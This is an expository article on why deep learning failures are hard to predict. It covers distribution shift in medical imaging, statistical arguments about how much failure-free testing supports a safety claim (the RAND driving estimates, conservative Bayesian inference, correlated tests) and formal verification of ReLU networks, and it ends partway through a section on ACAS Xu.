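# Predicting when deep learning systems will fail, and governing how they perform in use

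## Why the failures of deep learning systems are hard to predict

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of rules. Developers collect inputs paired with correct answers, then adjust the numbers inside a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs match those answers. Networks built this way find pedestrians in camera images, flag suspicious mammograms, steer robots and hold conversations. They also make mistakes, and whoever releases one would like to know beforehand where and how often it will make them. A good score in the laboratory is much less informative about this than one might expect.

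### What a test score measures

A label is the correct answer for an input, for example "pneumonia" for a particular chest X-ray. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe how developers usually divide a labelled collection. One part, the training set, drives the learning: a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output lies from the label, shifts the network's numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times over. A validation set helps the developers notice overfitting, which is when the network picks up accidents of the training examples that hold nowhere else. The test set stays unused until training ends, and the share of it that the finished network gets right is the held-out accuracy. (Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text, but developers score them in much the same way, on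 questions they have tried to keep out of the training data.)

The network wasn't trained on the test examples, so it can't score well by memorising them. If those examples are also a random sample of the inputs it will receive later, the score is a fair estimate of its later accuracy. If it gets 950 out of 1,000 right, its true accuracy is probably within 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

A held-out test score is a reliable guide to performance in use only if the test data resemble the data the system will receive there. Castro and colleagues give the example of a network that outlines brain tumours. It was developed on research scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The images differ in quality, and the patients differ in age and in which tumours they have. The held-out score does not reflect these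 differences, because the test set came from the same research collection as the training set. Teams also reuse a test set over many rounds of development, so information about it leaks into their design choices and the score drifts upwards. Once the system is in a clinic, the images arrive without labels, so nobody can simply recompute the accuracy.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that a held-out test does not in general give a realistic estimate of accuracy in use. Researchers discovered many of the failures reviewed in the paper only by running stress tests, or by collecting and labelling a completely new dataset from elsewhere.

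### Why ordinary software testing carries over badly

Engineers have mature methods for testing safety-critical software, which start from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do for every input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined which parts of the software section of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, would still apply if the software were a trained network. The first difficulty is that nobody has a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why developers use learning for the job. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs, although the car must avoid them too.

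The white paper's response is to treat the dataset as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki don't think a training set can serve that purpose, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to have the fewest examples of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they find that about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply when there is no specification, even if engineers can read the software's inner logic. If there is a specification but the logic is unreadable, as in a neural network, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but three quarters of the verification methods do not. These figures rest on judgements about which methods apply in principle, so they don't measure how many faults would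 go undetected. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still starts from the absence of specifications for learned components, and works around it with a "perception contract", a stated range of outputs that must contain the network's actual output across a chosen set of environments.

The next obstacle is knowing whether an output is right. Testers call the means of deciding this an oracle. Arithmetic is enough to check a payroll program, but checking a reading of a mammogram may take a biopsy or three years of follow-up. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that this difficulty is inherent, since people write such programs to get answers they don't already have. Companies usually buy labels from outside firms, which *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes can be expensive. A cheaper substitute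 is to check a relation between outputs. For example, slightly darkening a photograph should not make a network miss a pedestrian it detected before. Such checks expose inconsistency, but a network that misses the pedestrian in both versions would still pass.

Finally, a tester of ordinary code can often group inputs that the code handles identically and try one from each group. This doesn't work for networks, because a change that a person would hardly notice can change the output greatly. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening study in which an upgrade to the image-processing software altered the sharpness of mammograms, hardly visibly, and the AI reading them began to recall several times as many women for further examination. The audit itself shows how much such software varies in use. Among 498 mammography systems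 in the United Kingdom, it found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software and between three and ten image-processing versions or settings. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that sampling inputs to cover all such variety requires an accurate model of it, which is as hard to get as a network that generalises perfectly.

### Distribution shift

A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use goes by the name of distribution shift. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct answer. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

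- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change, so $P(X)$ is different, but a given input still has the same answer, so $P(Y|X)$ holds.
- **Label shift**, or prevalence shift in medicine: the mix of answers $P(Y)$ changes, but each answer still looks the same, so $P(X|Y)$ holds.
- **Concept shift**: the inputs stay as they were and the relation $P(Y|X)$ between input and answer changes.

All three appear in one study of breast screening, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services, then on live cases at 12 sites, where it did not influence any decision. The system gives each case a score and flags the woman for recall if the score passes a threshold.

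The first difficulty is that a system's inputs can change with the equipment that produces them. The system recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The two machines imaged different women, so this was not a controlled experiment, but Kelly and colleagues attribute the increase to the equipment, and the upgrade that Mackenzie and colleagues describe makes that easy to believe.

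Cancer was also more common in the later weeks of the live run than in the earlier ones. Under a pure label shift, where only the proportion of women with cancer changes, the system still catches the same fraction of cancers (its sensitivity) and clears the same fraction of healthy women (its specificity), but the share of its recalls that are correct changes. On the past mammograms, sensitivity was 54.1% and specificity 94.3%. If 17 women in 1,000 have cancer, those rates give about 9 cancers found and 56 false alarms, so one recall in seven is correct. If 34 have cancer, the same system finds about 18 cancers and raises 55 false alarms, so one recall in four is correct. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, lists choosing the threshold and assessing performance among the steps that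 need special care when prevalence changes.

The relation between image and answer depends on what counts as cancer. The 54.1% sensitivity comes from a demanding definition that includes every cancer found within 39 months, including 336 found between screening rounds and 789 found at the next round. Counting only the 876 cancers found at the original screen raises sensitivity to 91.3%, even though the images and the system's outputs are the same. The researchers changed the definition on purpose, to allow comparison with other studies, but a revised treatment protocol can have the same effect on a system already in use.

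Shifts seldom occur one at a time. Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold using images from around 2016. When the live run began in late 2023, the system recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They attributed the higher rates to a combination of newer machines, changed habits among the human readers and a different case mix. Telling such causes apart matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a light recalibration of the outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift but can make matters drastically worse if the images have changed. The two kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart because they can affect the outputs in the same way.

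### Declared, shown and frequent conditions

So anyone making a claim about reliability has to state which conditions it applies to. Engineers have three different concepts for describing these conditions, and they are easy to confuse.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer declares that a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) illustrates the idea with an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and airspeed. One can draw the envelope's boundary on paper because it involves only two quantities, but describing the conditions on a street takes far more.

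The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which evidence shows that the system meets its performance requirement. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose writing the envelope and the requirement together in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. In their example, a car's detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, under a listed set of conditions. These might include a clean camera or a slightly scratched lens. Their grid for wear and tear from use has 108 feasible combinations, and they build four more grids for other sources of camera trouble. Multiplying the five grids together would give about 80 million situations, without counting any variation in the street itself. Any tested envelope is therefore likely to have gaps, and a developer can easily declare a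 domain that is larger than the envelope.

The operational profile is how often each condition or kind of input occurs in actual use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) uses it to define the failure rate of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the network misclassifies input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ being the next input. The network determines $I$, but its users determine $Op$, so the failure rate can change even if the network stays the same.

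*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a case where this effect is large. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten, and the second test otherwise, would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The mixes in that evaluation were also illustrative, as is typical. A real profile for a language model would need the frequencies of combinations of task, language, expertise, conversation history and other factors, which are hard to measure because of privacy limits and gaps in the records.

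When the profile is known, the arithmetic can work very well. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a network to move a simulated robot to a goal past a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 tests, in which the robot succeeded 90.35% of the time and hit the obstacle 5.47% of the time. Every collision happened when the goal lay at least 38.47 inches away. They then divided the possible situations into 1,000 cells by obstacle speed, starting time and goal distance, took the success rate in each cell, and weighted it by how often that cell would come up under new conditions:

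$$\text{predicted success} = \sum_{\text{cells}} (\text{frequency in use}) \times (\text{success rate in tests})$$

The predictions were within 2% of the results of further simulations for four new sets of conditions, some much more dangerous than the original. But three numbers described everything in the simulated world that affected the outcome, and the researchers knew the frequencies because they had chosen them. O'Brien and colleagues leave camera images to future work, since many different pictures can fit one description. The method also needs at least one test in every cell, because knowing how often it snows doesn't help if the snowy cell is empty.

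### Three different predictions

"Will it fail?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A radiologist looking at one woman's scan wants to know whether the system is wrong about that scan. A hospital with a new scanner wants to know how accurate the system will be in that setting. A national screening programme wants to know how many failures to expect across all its hospitals in a year, which is like asking for the failure rate of a whole fleet of cars or chatbots. Knowing that the system is right on 95% of the hospital's scans doesn't tell the radiologist which scans are in the other 5%. The programme can't calculate its total from the hospitals' accuracies alone, because it also needs the operational profile, which here means how many women each hospital screens.

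The breast screening study shows that a system can still rank cases well when its threshold is wrong. Recall rates in the live run were far above target, so the forecast of how many women the system would recall at those services was wrong. Yet the probability that it scored a breast with cancer above one without was 0.98, the same as in the earlier phase.

Confidence scores, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and other runtime monitors, which track a system as it operates, provide evidence about whether it will fail on a single input. So does mathematical proof, where it can rule out failure for every input in a defined region. Predicting accuracy in a new setting requires designed tests and simulation of its conditions, a labelled sample from the setting, or estimates from its unlabelled data. Estimating fleet-wide failure rates requires statistics on many representative uses, taken from tests,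 forecasts that someone later checks, or records of the system in operation.

Measuring even fairly common failures can require more data than is easy to collect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points for a group of women takes roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in that group. Their live run, at 12 sites over about two months, included 73 such cancers in total.

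## Statistical theory: how much testing supports a claim of safety

The failures that matter most are often so rare that none occur during a test. A test without failures is encouraging, but a mediocre system would also pass a short one. We therefore need to know how long a test must be before a clean record is meaningful evidence of safety.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability $p$ on every trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next. A trial might be a mile of driving, a mammogram or a conversation. The chance that $n$ trials in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ makes $n$ large enough that a system with a rate of $p$ would get through unscathed at most 5% of the time:

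$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. It takes 2,995 trials without failure to show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, and about three million to show that they are rarer than one in a million. A single failure raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$ trials.

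The 95% confidence comes from the probability that a bad system would finish the test without a failure. This differs from the probability that a system is bad once it has finished without a failure, which also depends on how likely it was to be bad before the test.

The best-known application is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take 12.5 years.

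That is the favourable case, in which nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. More common events require far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the $3/p$ rule requires about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

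Kalra and Paddock's RAND report concluded that developers could not use test driving before release to establish that their vehicles were safe with respect to deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But most of that driving came after the service had opened to passengers, which is the order of events Kalra and Paddock were trying to avoid.

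### The limits argued in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier with ordinary software and a far stricter target. Critical systems in airliners must often have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure from each critical system, and an aircraft has many of them.

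In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Most of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examines possible ways around this problem.

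One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the removal of its first bug and its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The model may be sound, but the remaining bugs appear so rarely that there is almost no data to fit it to.

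Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers could try to measure the rate of joint failures directly, but that rate has to be as low as the failure rate of the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

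Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar place by way of Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing beliefs about the unknown failure rate, and updates it as data arrive. For an observer who starts out with no idea of the rate, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Anyone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of surviving a million must more or less believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

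Neither paper gives a number beyond which testing is hopeless. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulated test set-up and the oracle used to check the outputs could be trusted. The committee behind IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, seems to have accepted the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

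### Conservative Bayesian inference

But before a car goes on the road, developers have usually simulated it, reviewed its design and tested its emergency systems, and the $3/p$ rule doesn't account for any of this. A Bayesian prior can include this evidence, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence that detailed. The exact shape of the prior hardly matters when the data include many failures, but it matters a great deal when they include none or one. In that case, an assessor who chooses a prior because it makes the algebra convenient may be making the safety estimate too optimistic without noticing.

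Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. The assessor commits to only two statements about the unknown rate $X$ of deaths per mile:

$$\Pr(X \le \epsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal, a rate well below the one the company has to demonstrate, and $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal. The rate has a floor, $p_l$, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at $10^{-15}$.

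Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that $X$ is at or below the required rate $p$. When the test has no deaths, this worst-case prior has only two points. It places probability $\theta$ at $\epsilon$, because among cars that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to finish the test without a death. It places the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, because among cars that are too dangerous, one that only just fails the requirement is the most likely to do so. It places nothing between $\epsilon$ and $p$, because those rates meet the requirement and any probability there would raise that confidence.

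Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after $n$ miles without a death:

$$\Pr(X \le p \mid n \text{ clean miles}) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the desired confidence $c$ and solving for $n$, with both rates tiny, gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right]}{p-\epsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem. The required rate is the human rate, $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the goal is a hundred times lower, and $c$ is 0.95. For $\theta = 0.9$, the logarithm is $\ln 2.11 = 0.747$, and dividing by $1.079 \times 10^{-8}$ gives 69 million miles. For $\theta = 0.1$, it is $\ln 171 = 5.14$, which gives 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows below.

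| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 699 million |
| 0.10 | 476 million |
| 0.50 | 273 million |
| 0.90 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

An assessor who puts the probability that the goal has been met at 50% needs almost exactly the RAND distance. Strong prior evidence cuts the distance by three quarters, but it doesn't remove the 1993 limits, because most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In the 0.9 row, the assessor starts with 90% confidence, and the driving raises the guaranteed confidence only to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no driving at all.

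The method also cannot support a claim that the rate is below $\epsilon$, no matter how much clean driving is recorded, because the two prior statements give no reason to believe it is that low.

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. For a claimed rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate, and with $\theta$ still at 0.9, the formula requires about 186 million miles if there are no deaths. Zhao and colleagues find that one death raises this to 3.88 billion, roughly 20 times as many, because it changes which prior is the worst case. After a death, the prior least favorable to the claim puts the good car's rate at the floor of $10^{-15}$. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so it takes billions of miles without another death to make the dangerous car even less likely than the good one.

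No single prior is the most pessimistic for every question an assessor might ask. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for judging confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ gives over-optimistic estimates of the expected rate, and vice versa. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the approach to the probability that software gets through its next $m$ uses without failing. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the cautious answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, so the extra caution reflects what the assessor can't specify.

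### Where an honest θ could come from

Everything now hangs on $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues would base it mainly on past experience: of the earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification, what fraction turned out, after long use, to be as good as intended? Littlewood and Strigini had already worked out how far such experience goes. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

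$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

A $\theta$ of 0.9 therefore needs eight earlier successes and no failures. In the driving example, a success is a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. By the $3/p$ rule, confirming one such car on the road would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The eight earlier cars would also have to be similar enough to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software.

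So for deaths on the road, a track record of whole vehicles can't supply the number. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about separate safety subsystems, such as a monitor that only brings the car to a safe stop. Such a monitor can be simple and do without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means and compare it with far more old systems. This is probably the best available source of a high $\theta$, but the monitor's success depends on which emergencies the neural network creates, and that mix changes when the network does. Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want.

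Modest targets are much easier to support with testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If the required rate is one failure in 1,000 miles, the goal is one in 10,000 and $\theta$ is 0.9, the formula gives about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the $3/p$ rule. A company could drive either distance, and could also check a claimed track record.

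### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical work on vehicle safety, notes that the models in use typically make these assumptions about miles or events, and that software updates and changing surroundings can break them.

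Trials are not independent when failures come in bursts. A car that misreads the road in sudden heavy rain will probably misread the next stretch as well. To allow for this, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds another unknown to the model, $\lambda$, which is the probability that a trial fails given that the previous one failed. The trials are independent if $\lambda$ equals the overall failure rate, and failures cluster if $\lambda$ is higher. The assessor states a probability, $\phi_2$, that failures cluster.

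In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor assumes that the tests are independent, every test without a failure raises confidence in this claim. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, a long run of tests without a failure raises confidence at first but then lowers it, eventually towards zero.

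If tests are independent, a long enough run without failures is improbable at any fixed failure rate above zero. If tests are perfectly correlated, the first success guarantees all the others, so a million clean tests are as likely as one. A longer clean run therefore makes perfect correlation more probable relative to every other explanation. In practice, the tests might be correlated because the test generator produces only easy cases or because the oracle misses failures.

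A small doubt about whether test outcomes are independent can greatly weaken a claim of safety. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without a failure and an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000. If the outcomes are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If the assessor assigns even a 0.35% probability to the outcomes being correlated, the 99% bound becomes 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A system that just meets the goal has only a 37% chance of passing every test, while one with correlated outcomes is almost certain to pass them all. The clean record therefore raises the probability of correlation from 0.35% to roughly 1%, which is all the doubt a 99% claim allows.

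There are two ways out, neither of them easy. If the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, at

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\phi_2}$$

where $\theta$ is now the prior confidence that there are no faults and $b$ is the failure rate to rule out. With $\theta$ at 70% and $\phi_2$ at, say, 10%, the plateau is about 87.5%, and further testing won't move it. Salako and Zhao don't think this route is open to driving software that relies on machine learning. The other way out is to see a few failures. One failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation, so confidence can eventually climb towards certainty, though only after much more testing, and not if the initial suspicion of clustering was too strong. Otherwise the assessor has to go and check the test generator and the oracle, which no number of extra clean tests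 can replace.

### New software and new places

Once a developer fixes a fault, the earlier test results apply only to the old version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without any upper limit, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. The problem is worse for neural networks, because retraining can change their behaviour on any input.

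Moving to another city has much the same effect, because it changes the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues treat both cases with the same mathematics, where A is the fleet before the change of version or city and B is the fleet after it. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that B's failure rate is no higher than A's, and Zhao and colleagues again find the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim at $\theta = 0.9$. The company then needs to know how far B must drive to support the same claim.

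If $\phi$ is 1, A's record carries over in full and B needs no miles of its own. If $\phi$ is 0.99, B needs about 19 million death-free miles. If it is 0.8, B needs about 170 million, far more than A did. Starting again without A's record would take only 69 million miles, but it would require a fresh 90% confidence that B meets the engineering goal. The assessor in this example has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

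An even longer record for A doesn't necessarily help. The worst-case prior gives some probability to the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is slightly too dangerous to accept. Because the two are tied together, more clean miles for A make both more probable. Beyond a certain point, each extra clean mile in the old city therefore increases the distance required in the new one. This result comes from reasoning from the worst case. An assessor could rule out such a prior with solid evidence about how A and B differ, but not with a vague assurance that the update "shouldn't affect safety".

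Real fleets change often. The Waymo crash reports compiled in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cover three software versions and four metropolitan areas in less than a year. San Francisco had more than twice as many crashes per estimated mile as Phoenix. A single total for such a fleet averages over different software versions and driving conditions.

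Recent extensions haven't removed this limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds on how often a vehicle's software misclassifies its inputs, but restricts their use to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. It also leaves open how an error rate per classification translates into risk per mile.

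### Trends in human take-overs

Test fleets produce one kind of event, the disengagement, in large numbers. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the software to the safety driver behind the wheel during a road test, and companies have to report every one. Disengagements per mile tend to fall as a company gains experience, but this decline does not necessarily mean that safety is improving.

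Zhao and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They found that the models gave useful forecasts of the disengagement curve after being corrected for their past errors. They recommend these forecasts for planning tests but argue firmly against using them to decide whether a car is safe, and their reasons seem sound.

A disengagement count depends on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, and a dangerous moment goes unrecorded if neither the driver nor the car notices it and no crash follows. As the software improves, drivers trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements may drop partly because drivers have stopped catching mistakes. A company under pressure to show a falling count can also lower it without making the car safer.

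Even with a perfect count, the latest update could be less safe than the version before it. Failures can trend downward over fifty versions without every version improving on the last, and the newest version is the one about to carry passengers. If it is much worse, the extrapolated curve won't show this until failures start to arrive sooner than forecast.

Zhao and colleagues do see one legitimate use for such trends in a safety argument, as a source for the prior. A growth model fitted to carefully cleaned records of hazardous situations might supply the confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$. Its statements of 99% confidence would then have to be right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

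## Mathematical proof: showing that a network cannot fail within a defined region

A test tries some inputs, and statistics then has to say something about the rest. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that would turn up only once in a billion miles. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, writes the goal like this, for a network $f$, a region of inputs $D$ and a property $\varphi$:

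$$\forall x \in D:\quad y = f(x) \Rightarrow \varphi(x, y)$$

In words, whenever the input $x$ lies in $D$, the output $y$ has the property $\varphi$. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of one particular photograph by up to some small amount never changes the network's answer. A person has to choose $D$ and $\varphi$, and a computer then does the proving, which is called formal verification. Most of the disagreement about the value of these proofs is about the choice of $D$ and $\varphi$.

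### A small network, worked in full

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with two such units and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

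The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of values through the network. Since both inputs lie in $[0,1]$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ both lie in $[-1,1]$. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value in $[0,1]$, and $y$ lies in $[0,2]$. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. For $y$ to equal 2, both units would have to output 1 at once, which would require $x_1 - x_2$ to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it bounds each unit separately.

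So we split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. So $y \le 1$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs $x_2 - x_1$, which is again at most 1. So $y \le 1$.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so $y \le 1$ everywhere and the property holds. If the property had been $y \le 0.5$, the same split would have neither proved nor disproved it, but testing the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ would have shown it to be false.

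Branch and bound is a procedure for checking whether a network satisfies a property for every input in a defined region. A program computes a range that is sure to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the whole range satisfies the property, the network does too. If not, the program looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the problem in two and tries again on each half. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

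Each ReLU can be on or off, so every unit whose sign isn't settled can double the number of cases. Two units allow four combinations (only two of which matter in the example), ten allow 1,024, and 300 allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Programs avoid most of these combinations by considering only one state for any unit whose sign is the same throughout the region. A smaller region leaves fewer signs unsettled, which is one reason so many published proofs cover only tiny regions.

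Tighter bounds also reduce the need to split into cases. A program can enclose each ReLU between two straight lines instead of using an interval. Write $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$. On $[-1,1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$, and the other unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, never rises above $(1-z)/2$. When the two lines are added, the $z$ terms cancel and the sum is 1, which proves $y \le 1$ without splitting. Carrying such lines from layer to layer is called linear bound propagation. The slack at each unit still accumulates in deep networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that over-approximation can produce "stupid mistakes", but also finds that it works well in practice.

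### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early landmark whose successor is Marabou, in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, with rules for ReLUs. It searches for an input in the region that violates the property, splitting a ReLU into cases only when necessary. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

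Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up, which is still a standard test, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. One property is that the network never advises that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

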